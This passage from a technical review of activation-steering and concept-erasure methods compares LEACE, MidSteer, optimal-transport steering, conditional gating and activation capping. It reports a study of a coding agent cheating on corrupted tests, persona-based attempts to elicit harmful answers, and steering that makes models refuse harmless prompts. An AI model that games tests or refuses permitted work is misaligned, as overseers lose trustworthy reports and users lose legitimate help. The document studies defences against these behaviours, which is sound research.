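| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

This is close to a comparison at matched effect, because both methods meet the same linear requirement. LEACE, which makes the smaller edit, did much less damage. But SAL also leaves out the constant b, which LEACE uses to keep the average activation unchanged, so some of SAL's extra damage may come from shifting that average.

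The rule that changes activations least can still ruin a model's predictions. After LEACE removed part-of-speech information from Pythia 12B, the model predicted text worse than one that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Some loss was unavoidable because parts of speech help to predict words, but the table doesn't show how much of the loss was collateral damage.

### Switching one concept for another

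In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that directional ablation is a special case of LEACE when activations have zero mean and identity covariance. The formula shows that the two rules also agree under a weaker condition, when σ lies along an axis of the covariance ellipsoid and the average activation has no projection on σ. Real activations needn't meet either condition.

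They then replace erasure with other targets. If τ is the covariance with the label that the edited activations should have, the cheapest rule is

r(x) = x + g(x)(τ − σ).

Setting τ to zero gives LEACE. Setting τ to −σ gives LEACE-Switch, which swaps the concept with its absence. In the worked case, it exchanges (2, 1) with (0, 1), and (0, −1) with (−2, −1). The requirement still applies to each entry separately, so the choice of M doesn't affect the result here either.

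A swap is a poor fit for safety because a developer who wants to make toxic text harmless doesn't want to make harmless text toxic. MidSteer sets τ to the covariance between the activations and a second concept's label, so the first concept takes on the second's linear trace. When Gaintseva and colleagues turned horses into motorcycles in an image generator, LEACE-Switch also made the images worse when the prompt asked for motorcycles. Those images' score for resembling motorcycles fell from 70.7 to 53.3 under LEACE-Switch but stayed at 70.7 under MidSteer.

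Because MidSteer matches covariances rather than averages, it moves the average state with the first concept to the average state with the second only if the two concepts are equally common in the data. If the second is half as common as the first, the edited average ends up half as far from the overall average as it should be.

The goal of the safety test on Llama-2-7B-chat was to switch toxicity to helpfulness. A full switch is strength 1 for MidSteer and strength 2 for the other two methods.

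| Method and strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts kept (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Ordinary steering, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

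MidSteer reduced toxicity the most, without visible damage to the unrelated concepts. Comparing the methods at equal strength favours MidSteer, because strength 3 is three full switches for MidSteer and one and a half for the others. That doesn't explain the whole gap, since raising the other methods' strength to 5 didn't lower toxicity further. But helpfulness never rose, so the result looks more like partial suppression of toxicity than a switch to helpfulness.

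### Moving one group onto another

Erasing toxicity may be the wrong aim, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery*. They instead edit only the activations with the unwanted concept, and require the average of the edited activations to match the average of the rest.

Among such rules, the smallest edit comes from adding the difference of means to every activation in the unwanted group. The requirement fixes the group's average movement, and moving some activations further than others can only raise the average squared movement. This gives a justification for ordinary steering vectors, and it also holds for every fixed M.

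In the worked case, the rule shifts the two states with label 1 by (−2, 0), exactly onto the two states with label 0. The mean squared distance moved over all four states is 2, twice that of LEACE. But LEACE leaves the model in (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which it never produces without an edit, while the shift leaves it in natural states. Erasure and steering are different requirements, so LEACE's smaller edit can't replace the shift when the goal is steering.

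A shift leaves the shape of the group unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore also derive a rule that matches the covariance. With m₁ and Σ₁ for the unwanted group's average and covariance, and m₂ and Σ₂ for the other group's, it is

r(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), where A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

With only one entry, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Under this stronger requirement, the smallest edit again depends on how we measure distance, because covariance includes how the entries vary together. Suppose both groups average zero, Σ₁ is the identity and Σ₂ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. If the distance weights both entries equally, the smallest edit sends (0, 1) to about (0.45, 0.89). As the weight on the first entry grows, the smallest edit approaches a rule that sends (0, 1) to about (0, 0.71). Both rules match the covariance exactly.

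Singh and colleagues tested both rules on GPT-2 Large, applying them to activations closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the shift alone and to 0.29 when the covariance was matched as well. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and 30.7 with both, so the rule that reduced toxicity more also harmed fluency more. The test doesn't show which rule would preserve fluency better at the same toxicity. DExperts, an earlier method that doesn't edit activations in this way, reached a toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2.

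### Matching whole distributions

Averages and covariances describe a group completely only if it is Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction. Optimal transport requires the edited activations to match the target group's whole distribution, and looks for the rule that does this with the least average squared movement. For two Gaussian groups, this is Singh and colleagues' second rule. If the groups also have equal covariances, that rule is the plain shift.

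*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical by treating each entry separately. The method sorts each entry's values within each group, pairs them in order, and fits a line through the pairs. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 in the toxic group and 2, 4 and 6 in the other, the line doubles each value and matches the other group exactly. A plain shift adds 2 and gives 3, 4 and 5. When the goal is to reduce a concept, the method doesn't change values outside the range in the toxic sample, where the fitted line is least reliable.

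A rule that handles each entry separately misses the relations between entries. If two entries are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other, each entry can have the same distribution in both groups. The rule then changes nothing, even though the groups differ.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the fitted line with the shift alone. All figures are percentages, and the exam results come from the toxicity experiment:

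| Model | Measure | No steering | Shift | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic continuations | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma2-2B | General knowledge exam | 53.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Truthfulness test | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic continuations | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Llama3-8B | General knowledge exam | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Truthfulness test | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

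Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a constant shift can push activations out of their natural distribution and hurt the model. This problem made no visible difference on toxicity. The fitted line did slightly better on truthfulness, and it also needs less tuning. When the aim was to make Gemma write about a chosen subject, the line worked best at its intended full strength, while the shift had to be about 2.5 times as strong as intended.

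Toxic text includes threats, insults and obscenity, which might occupy separate regions of activation space. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore sort each group of activations into clusters, pair the clusters by optimal transport, and move each activation by a mixture of the clusters' displacements, with nearby clusters weighted more heavily.

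In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) proves that these displacements, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means, however the method pairs the clusters. Clustering can therefore only matter for activations whose mixture weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the published CHaRS code, they hardly differ, and Makarov found CHaRS statistically equivalent to adding the difference of means at every layer in all eight tests.

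A version with 32 clusters and a much stronger preference for the nearest ones did better. At strength 3, it left 37 to 39 per cent less toxicity than the plain shift on Gemma-2-2B and 51 to 61 per cent less on Granite-3.1-2B. When Makarov compared the methods at matched toxicity, the clustered version's perplexity was 7 per cent lower on Gemma and 12.5 per cent lower on Granite. Much of the gain may come from finding a better single direction rather than from treating activations differently, because a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left about 30 per cent less toxicity than the plain shift.

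### Large edits behind a small average

An average squared distance of 1 could mean that a rule moves each of 1,000 activations by 1, or that it moves ten of them by 10 and does not move the rest. LEACE moves each activation in proportion to the size of g(x), so activations with the most extreme readings move furthest. In the worked case, a state at (5, −5) would move to (−5, −5), a distance of 10. If such states are rare in the sample, they barely affect the average.

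The choice of sample therefore matters. A rule fitted to ordinary text could change activations only slightly on average and still drastically change a coding agent's activations when the agent is deciding whether to delete a failing test, because ordinary text rarely includes that situation.

### Traces that survive erasure

LEACE removes only linear traces of a concept. Suppose an activation has one entry, which is −2 or 2 when the concept is present and −1 or 1 when it is absent, with all four values equally likely. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a probe based on the entry's absolute value still detects the concept perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could use such a trace.

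Removing nonlinear traces is harder. Avitan and colleagues do it in small steps that stay near natural states. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to encode activations without the concept and another to rebuild them from the code and the concept's label. Changing the label then steers the activation. The guarantee of complete erasure assumes that reconstruction is perfect and that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the activation. Such independence is unlikely for a concept like toxicity. Erasing nonlinear traces can also backfire, as it did with every quadratic method tested in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025). In the same tests, LEACE reliably made concepts harder to learn.

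Even linear traces of an erased concept can remain within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays in which a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. Suppose 70 per cent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 20 per cent of those without. If the tube makes no difference to the average activation within either diagnosis, the overall averages with and without a tube still differ by half the gap between the two diagnoses' average activations. An edit that makes the overall averages equal must therefore either close that gap, which removes the linear signal of the diagnosis, or leave the tube linearly readable within a diagnosis. He and colleagues found that the tube stayed readable after LEACE.

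The same conflict could arise for a coding agent that cheats mostly when its tests contradict one another. An edit that erased every linear trace of cheating across all tasks combined would either remove the linear signal that the tests are contradictory or leave cheating linearly readable among tasks of the same kind.

### An absent concept and an unchanged behaviour

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. They used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession from the vectors. Its accuracy for men and women in the same profession typically differed by 0.198 before the edit and by 0.084 after it. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear probe could predict gender from those vectors across the whole sample.

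## Editing only when the unsafe behaviour appears

An editing rule applied to a whole population of activations can leave most of them unchanged. For example, a coding agent spends most of a long run reading files, writing code and running tests, and only occasionally considers cheating. An edit that acts only then stays close to the original model because it acts rarely, which the distance between two activations can't measure.

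Suppose one edit moves every token's activation by 1, while another moves 2 per cent of them by 5 and ignores the rest.

| Measure | Constant edit | Rare edit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens edited | 100% | 2% |
| Average size | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average squared size | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average cubed size | 1 | 2.5 |
| Largest size | 1 | 5 |

The rare edit is smaller on average but larger in the worst case. It loses its advantage if it acts too often. The two edits have the same average squared size when the rare edit acts on 4 per cent of tokens, and the same average size when it acts on 20 per cent.

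The right measure depends on how damage grows with the size of the edit. Meek and colleagues suggest that every edited token may carry some risk of a side effect. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 whatever the edit's size, then over 1,000 tokens the constant edit has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one side effect, and the rare edit, which changes only 20 of them, has a 2 per cent chance. But if the model tolerates edits up to size 3 and breaks down beyond that, the constant edit is harmless and the rare one does damage at every token it changes.

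### Deciding when to edit

The simplest approach is to edit only when a detector's score exceeds a threshold. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one such method, conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors. A condition vector represents the context that calls for steering, and a behaviour vector represents the wanted behaviour. CAST adds the behaviour vector only when the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold.

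Accounts of CAST differ on how long the steering lasts. *GAPS* (2026) lists it among methods that switch steering on or off at each token, whereas Meek and colleagues describe a check on the prompt that switches steering on for the whole answer. In that version, few prompts trigger the edit, but it stays on throughout the answer when they do. The method in *GAPS* checks each entry of the activation separately and changes it only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one.

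*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* replaces the on/off decision with a strength between 0 and 1. A classifier at each layer estimates the probability p that a token's activation is of the unwanted kind, and the edit moves the activation a fraction p of the way to its steered version. An edit of length 5 therefore shrinks to 4.5 when p is 0.9 and to 0.25 when p is 0.05, so harmless tokens still move a little.

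A cap uses the projection on the steering direction v as its own detector. With v scaled to length 1 and a limit of τ, it replaces h with

h − max(0, v·h − τ)v.

The cap barely moves an activation just above the limit, so it avoids the sudden jump that a threshold causes. If no token's projection may exceed τ, the cap makes the shortest possible edit at every token, so it is smallest on every row of the table. A constant shift would have to be as large as the largest excess. Minimising the average edit conflicts with minimising the largest one only when the requirement is broader, such as a limit on how often the agent cheats over a whole run.

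*AlphaSteer* (2025) instead adds Δh to each activation h, where Δ is a matrix trained so that Δh is close to zero on harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r on harmful ones. Suppose the harmless activations in the training sample are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The rule Δh = ½(h₁ − h₂)r leaves all three unchanged and moves a harmful activation at (5, 3) by r. It would also move a new harmless activation at (3, 1) by r, because the sample contained no harmless activations with h₁ ≠ h₂.

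If the sample of harmless activations is varied enough, only the zero matrix sends all of them exactly to zero. The method therefore has to rely on directions in which harmless activations are small. Nguyen and colleagues make the same assumption when they weight movement by the second-moment matrix.

### Capping along the Assistant direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping to keep chat models in their usual persona. They had three models play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and subtracted the average role-playing activation from the default assistant's average activation to get a direction. When an activation's projection on this direction falls below a limit, the method raises it to the limit.

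Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent across 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so performance elsewhere may be somewhat worse.

The cap still edits ordinary responses frequently, though these edits are probably small. The best limit was the 25th percentile of projections in a mixture of default and role-playing responses, which is roughly the default assistant's own average. If the assistant's projections are spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary responses fall below the limit. The method also acts at 8 layers in one model and 16 in another.

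Distance from the usual assistant persona is also an imperfect sign of danger. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers to a later question was between 0.39 and 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers as the demon. Requests for fiction in a particular voice also moved the models away from the assistant, so the cap would act on harmless creative writing, which none of the four ability tests covers.

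### The reward-hacking study

Meek and colleagues make the most direct comparison of constant and occasional editing. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They ran 30 tasks twice each, for up to 120 turns, and also ran the uncorrupted versions to check that the model could still solve ordinary problems. In earlier runs, the model had cheated on 10 of these 30 tasks (33%), compared with 42 of the full set of 103 (41%).

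They steered at layer 35, on every reasoning token, with three kinds of vector:

- The difference of means between passages that choose to cheat and passages that decline, which they subtracted or capped.
- A trained vector that makes 108 sentences committing to a cheat less likely and a few honest alternatives more likely. They trained one version for addition and one for capping.
- A vector pointing towards reasoning that cites a written policy against cheating. They added it, or used it with a floor, which raises projections that are too low.

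For comparison, they also put the written policy in the prompt without steering. These are some of the results, as percentages of 60 runs:

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved uncorrupted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Policy in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Difference of means, cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Difference of means, cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Difference of means, cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
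| Difference of means, subtract 2 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Difference of means, subtract 6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Trained vector, cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Trained vector, add 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Policy vector, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Policy vector, add 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |

Steering clearly works here. With the most selective cap, the model still cheated 10 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit makes the cap act more often and move activations further, and this eliminated the remaining cheating.

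Most of the differences in ability are too small to interpret. A rise from 75 to 82 per cent is only four more solved tasks, and 82 is within the unsteered model's 90 per cent confidence interval of 65 to 83.

Meek and colleagues also measured how far each method moves the model's activations. They computed the Mahalanobis length of each edit, using the covariance of activations on reasoning tokens from 42 earlier runs in which the model had cheated. They then averaged this length over all tokens, counting tokens the cap left unchanged as zero. They report that capping disturbs the model's activations less than constant addition does.

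Each setting's push comes from only five runs, on the same five tasks for every setting, while the rates of cheating and solving come from the full set. Subtracting 2 from every token gives the same push in any text, so the small sample matters only for the cap, whose push depends on how often the agent comes close to cheating. If the agent cheated as often as it does without steering, five runs would include no cheating about a fifth of the time.

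Averaging lengths also favours occasional edits. In the example with sizes 1 and 5, the rare edit is a tenth of the other edit's size when lengths are averaged, and half its size when squares are averaged.

The size of the push may undervalue capping, because it measures how far an activation moves and not how unusual it ends up. If a projection is 3 standard deviations above average, capping it at 1 standard deviation above moves it by 2 and leaves it more typical. Subtracting 2 from a projection that is already 1 standard deviation below average moves it just as far, but leaves it 3 below average.

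The study shows that an occasional edit can remove nearly all the cheating. It doesn't show that editing less often protected the model's abilities.

At the same rate of cheating, the agent solves about as many ordinary tasks with the cap as with the subtraction. With the trained vectors, which differ between the two methods, addition did better. There was good reason to expect the cap to help, because the highest projection shortly before the agent acts predicted cheating better than the average projection did, which suggests that the signal comes in brief spikes. Perhaps the constant edits were too small to do visible damage, or 60 runs were too few to show it.

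The constant edit had an effect outside coding. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question. The character lied in 33 per cent of stories without steering, in 56 per cent when they added 16 times the cheating direction, and in 27 per cent when they subtracted it. They didn't run this test with the cap.

They argue that steering is more robust than a prompt because one adversarial sentence in the user's message undid most of the written policy's benefit. That's plausible, but they didn't test the steered model against the same sentence.

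### Toxicity against fluency and knowledge

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* tests whether adjusting the strength improves existing steering methods. The classifiers learned from only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the least toxic text, on condition that perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5 per cent and accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 3 per cent. This matches the methods on damage instead of effect. The table gives toxicity in per cent:

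| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means, scaled | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Probe directions (ITI) | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe directions, scaled | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Scaling lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, including with a method based on optimal transport. This is better evidence for selective editing than the reward-hacking study provides, because each comparison uses the same underlying steering method with and without scaling.

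However, Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are easy to tell apart from toxic text, so the classifier can keep the method from editing them. A history lesson that quotes a slur would be a harder test. The benefit also depends on the classifier, since one that always output 0.5 would reduce the method to constant steering at half strength.

### Switching off on unfamiliar prompts

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses a gate that checks whether a prompt resembles the data used to build the steering method, not whether the model is about to misbehave. The gate scores how far the activation at the prompt's last token is from that data, and finds the share r of reference prompts with lower scores. The steering strength is the smaller of 1 and (1 − r)/(1 − p), where p is a chosen cutoff. With p = 0.8, a prompt with r = 0.7 gets full steering, one with r = 0.9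 gets half, and one with r = 1, which is further from the data than every reference prompt, gets none.

The researchers fitted the steering to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and then tested LLaMA3.1-8B on other subjects as well. They also added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, to ordinary steering. The figures are percentages, and the TruthfulQA column counts answers that are both true and informative:

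| Method | TruthfulQA | School maths | General knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Their method, no gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| Their method, gated | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |
| Difference of means, no gate | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Difference of means, gated | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |

The gate prevents severe damage while largely preserving the intended effect, mostly by not steering. At a slightly stricter cutoff, the average steering strength was 7 per cent on maths problems and zero on the exam. Those prompts were also easier to recognise because their format differed from that of the TruthfulQA questions. On two sets of trivia questions in the same format as TruthfulQA, the average was 30 and 50 per cent.

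Turning steering off on unfamiliar prompts is a questionable default for safety, because a harmful request in an unusual form would get little or no steering, just as a maths problem does. The method also sets the gate once, at the end of the prompt, and keeps that value for the whole answer, even though cheating may not come up in a coding agent's reasoning until tens of thousands of tokens later.

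### Missed cases and false alarms

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts with a similar structure or the same alarming words. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model still didn't refuse, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of its edit using a signal of harmfulness.

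| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 / 1 | 68 / 1 | 69 / 3 | 82 / 1 |
| Constant | 4 / 33 | 10 / 37 | 12 / 52 | 13 / 72 |
| CAST | 18 / 18 | 33 / 9 | 19 / 29 | 42 / 23 |
| AdaSteer | 12 / 16 | 23 / 4 | 12 / 35 | 12 / 13 |
| AlphaSteer | 8 / 6 | 27 / 4 | 12 / 26 | 34 / 5 |

Selective methods cause far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than constant steering does, but they usually let more harmful ones through. On Llama, they all still cause many false refusals. Most of the harmless prompts that Llama refused under AlphaSteer had the same structure as a harmful prompt, so the edit was responding partly to the form of the request.

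An edit that shrinks to zero on one kind of harmless input can still impair the model on another. With AlphaSteer, Mistral refused only 4 per cent of the harmless prompts, but its accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by 10 percentage points.

When the unsafe behaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most edits unnecessary. Suppose 2 per cent of tokens need an edit of size 5, and a detector fires on 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The edit then acts on 6.7 per cent of all tokens, and nearly three-quarters of those didn't need one. Its average squared size over all tokens is 1.68, compared with 1 for the constant edit of size 1. Applying the edit at 90 per cent strength to the tokens that need it and 5 per cent strength to the rest gives the same average size, 0.34, but an average square of only 0.47. A scaled edit therefore suits an unreliable detector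 better if large mistakes do disproportionate harm.

Missed cases add up over a long run. If an agent considers cheating ten times and a detector has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each occasion, the chance that it catches all ten is only about 35 per cent. A constant edit avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a detector. Detection also isn't enough by itself, since an edit can stop the detector from flagging the behaviour without changing the behaviour.

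Thresholds also have to suit the inputs. When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to general written tasks, the distribution of projections changed, and they needed 91 examples from the new tasks to choose new thresholds. Capping did worse than addition on these tasks. With vectors trained for these tasks, 18 per cent of answers involved cheating and 8 per cent were degenerate under one cap, compared with 12 and 6 per cent when a vector was added.

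A change of language can have the same effect. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the search for the Assistant direction in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They compared the model's average default state in each language with a limit set on English text. Only the English average was above the limit, so in the other 30 languages the cap would act on the model's normal state, moving it furthest in the languages with the least text online.

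The limit is so close to the English average that it leaves little room for any shift. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap in these languages, so its effect on the answers is unknown. It might make them safer, because constant steering towards the assistant cut harmful answers across nine languages from 51 to 23 per cent. But the edit would no longer be selective, and tests in English wouldn't reveal this.

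## Measuring what else an edit changes

Every measure of an edit's size implies that if two edits achieve the same required effect, the one it ranks as smaller should do less collateral harm, including on inputs not used to tune either edit. Researchers can test this prediction directly, but few have.

### A test for a notion of closeness

The informative cases are pairs of edits on which two measures disagree. Suppose two edits both cut a coding agent's cheating to 3 per cent. The first has the shorter vector, and the second has the lower KL divergence. If the first costs the agent 4 points on ordinary coding tasks and the second costs 1, that counts in favour of KL divergence. One pair could easily be a fluke, so a proper test needs many pairs, at several layers and in several models:

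1. Tune the strength of each edit on one set of inputs until all the edits achieve the same required effect.
2. Freeze the edits and check on new inputs that their effects still match.
3. On further inputs, measure the model's abilities, the fluency of its long answers, and safety behaviours that the edits should leave alone.
4. Count how often each measure picked the less harmful edit.

Step 3 has to cover worst cases as well as averages. An edit that makes an agent slightly worse at everything can have the same average score as one that makes it delete a user's files once in a thousand runs. Rare failures take many runs to find. If an edit causes harm in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 runs will show no harm.

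*How Far Can You Steer?* comes close to this procedure, although it limits the damage and compares the effects instead of the other way round. It adds difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It chooses the layer by the effect on behaviour alone, then chooses whichever strength has the largest effect while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It then freezes the edit and uses new questions to test whether it still works and stays within the limit.

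The effects on behaviour were consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the first set of questions and the new ones. The edits stayed within budget less consistently. Only 37.5 per cent passed both checks with a budget of 1 point, compared with 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5.

The low figure at 1 point may reflect the size of the tests more than damage. An edit passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval stays within the budget on all three tests. Suppose an edit turns 3 per cent of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 3 per cent from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the interval extends more than 1 point below zero, so the edit fails. An edit like this needs some luck to pass the first time, and the same luck again on the new questions.

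The study also found that its learned vectors changed the target behaviour much more than random vectors of the same length, vectors learned from shuffled labels, or vectors with the same off-target KL divergence. Edits of equal size can therefore differ greatly in effect, so comparing their harm at equal size is no substitute for comparing it at equal effect.

### The same sentence from an edited model

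An edit's side effects on free text are hard to measure because models generate text partly at random. If a model is equally likely to write "fix" or "repair", two runs will differ at that word half the time even without an edit. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this source of difference by working out what a given sentence would have been if the edited model had generated it with the same random draws.

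The Gumbel-max trick samples a token by adding an independent random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is in the added numbers, which can be reused when sampling from the edited model.

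Suppose the model scores "Paris" at 2 and "Rome" at 1, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit changes the scores to 1.8 and 1.4, the same random numbers give totals of 2.1 and 2.3, and the edited model writes "Rome".

For an existing sentence, nobody knows what the random numbers were, so the method draws a set that would have produced it:

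1. At each position, compute the original model's scores. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of those scores.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, cut off so that it can't exceed the winning total.
3. Subtract the scores from the totals to get the random numbers.
4. Let the edited model write the sentence again, using these numbers at the same positions. If it writes past the end of the original, draw new ones.

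An edit that changes no probabilities gives back the original sentence word for word.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to five changes, using GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. Two used MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a single fact. One changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and the other changed where koalas live from Australia to New Zealand. Two were steering edits, one towards honesty and one that used Singh and colleagues' rule to make activations from men's biographies match those from women's. The fifth was instruction tuning. For each change, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. Few of these sentences should relate to the change, so a precise change would leave them nearly untouched.

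MEMIT was the most precise, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent between the original and rewritten text. Edit distance here is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. Steering and instruction tuning changed more. In one example, instruction tuning changed a text about an Egyptian weightlifter born on 18 June 1987 into one about a squash player with the same birthday.

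The two edits aren't matched for effect, because moving one museum is a much narrower change than making a model honest. The distance can also exaggerate the damage. Each random number is tied to a fixed position in the text, so one harmless extra word pairs every later word with a different random number.

For the Louvre edit, Ravfogel and colleagues also rewrote 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the rewritten sentences, 54.6 per cent placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. One original sentence said that Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the rewritten version said that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. This may not count as collateral change, since a museum in Rome is more likely to have been founded by a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow that such changes may come from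 associations the model already had, and not from the edit.

The sentence a model would have produced depends partly on how we assume it samples tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and an edit changes these to 20, 40 and 40. One alternative to Gumbel noise is to draw a number between 0 and 1, then add up the probabilities in order and pick the token that takes the total past that number. A draw of 0.65 picks the second token before the edit and the third after it, although the edit raised both equally. With Gumbel noise, the second token would stay. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer the Gumbel method partly for this reason. They prove that it is the only choice if sampling adds independent noise from one distribution to every score, but they accept that other reasonable methods would give different sentences.

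The models are old (GPT2-XL dates from 2019), and the researchers couldn't get MEMIT to work on LLaMA3-8b. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to education. In *Gumbel Machine*, they recover the random numbers behind a student's essay, change the prompt to ask for a different mark, and generate the essay again. Multiplying the random numbers by an adjustable weight controls how close the new version stays to the old one. On essays by learners of English, this approach stayed closer to the originals and was better at reaching the intended mark than three other methods. Researchers could also use the technique to compare steering edits at matched effect, but neither study does that.

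### Effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by three criteria. Their edits multiply selected activations by learned numbers to switch a model's completion of "Rome is in" between "Italy" and "France".

- An effective edit makes the correct answer beat the wrong one, and does the reverse when its sign is flipped.
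- A faithful edit leaves the other tokens alone. The score for this is the KL divergence.
- A minimal edit has few adjustable numbers that differ noticeably from zero (by at least 0.01).

Keeping these scores separate is useful because an edit can do well on one and badly on another. But two of them don't quite match their descriptions. The faithfulness score, like any total divergence, also penalises the intended change. The minimality score counts the numbers used to specify an edit, regardless of how far the edit moves the activation. Tripling an activation of length 10 moves it by 20 but counts as one number, while a steering vector that moves it by 1 can count as hundreds.

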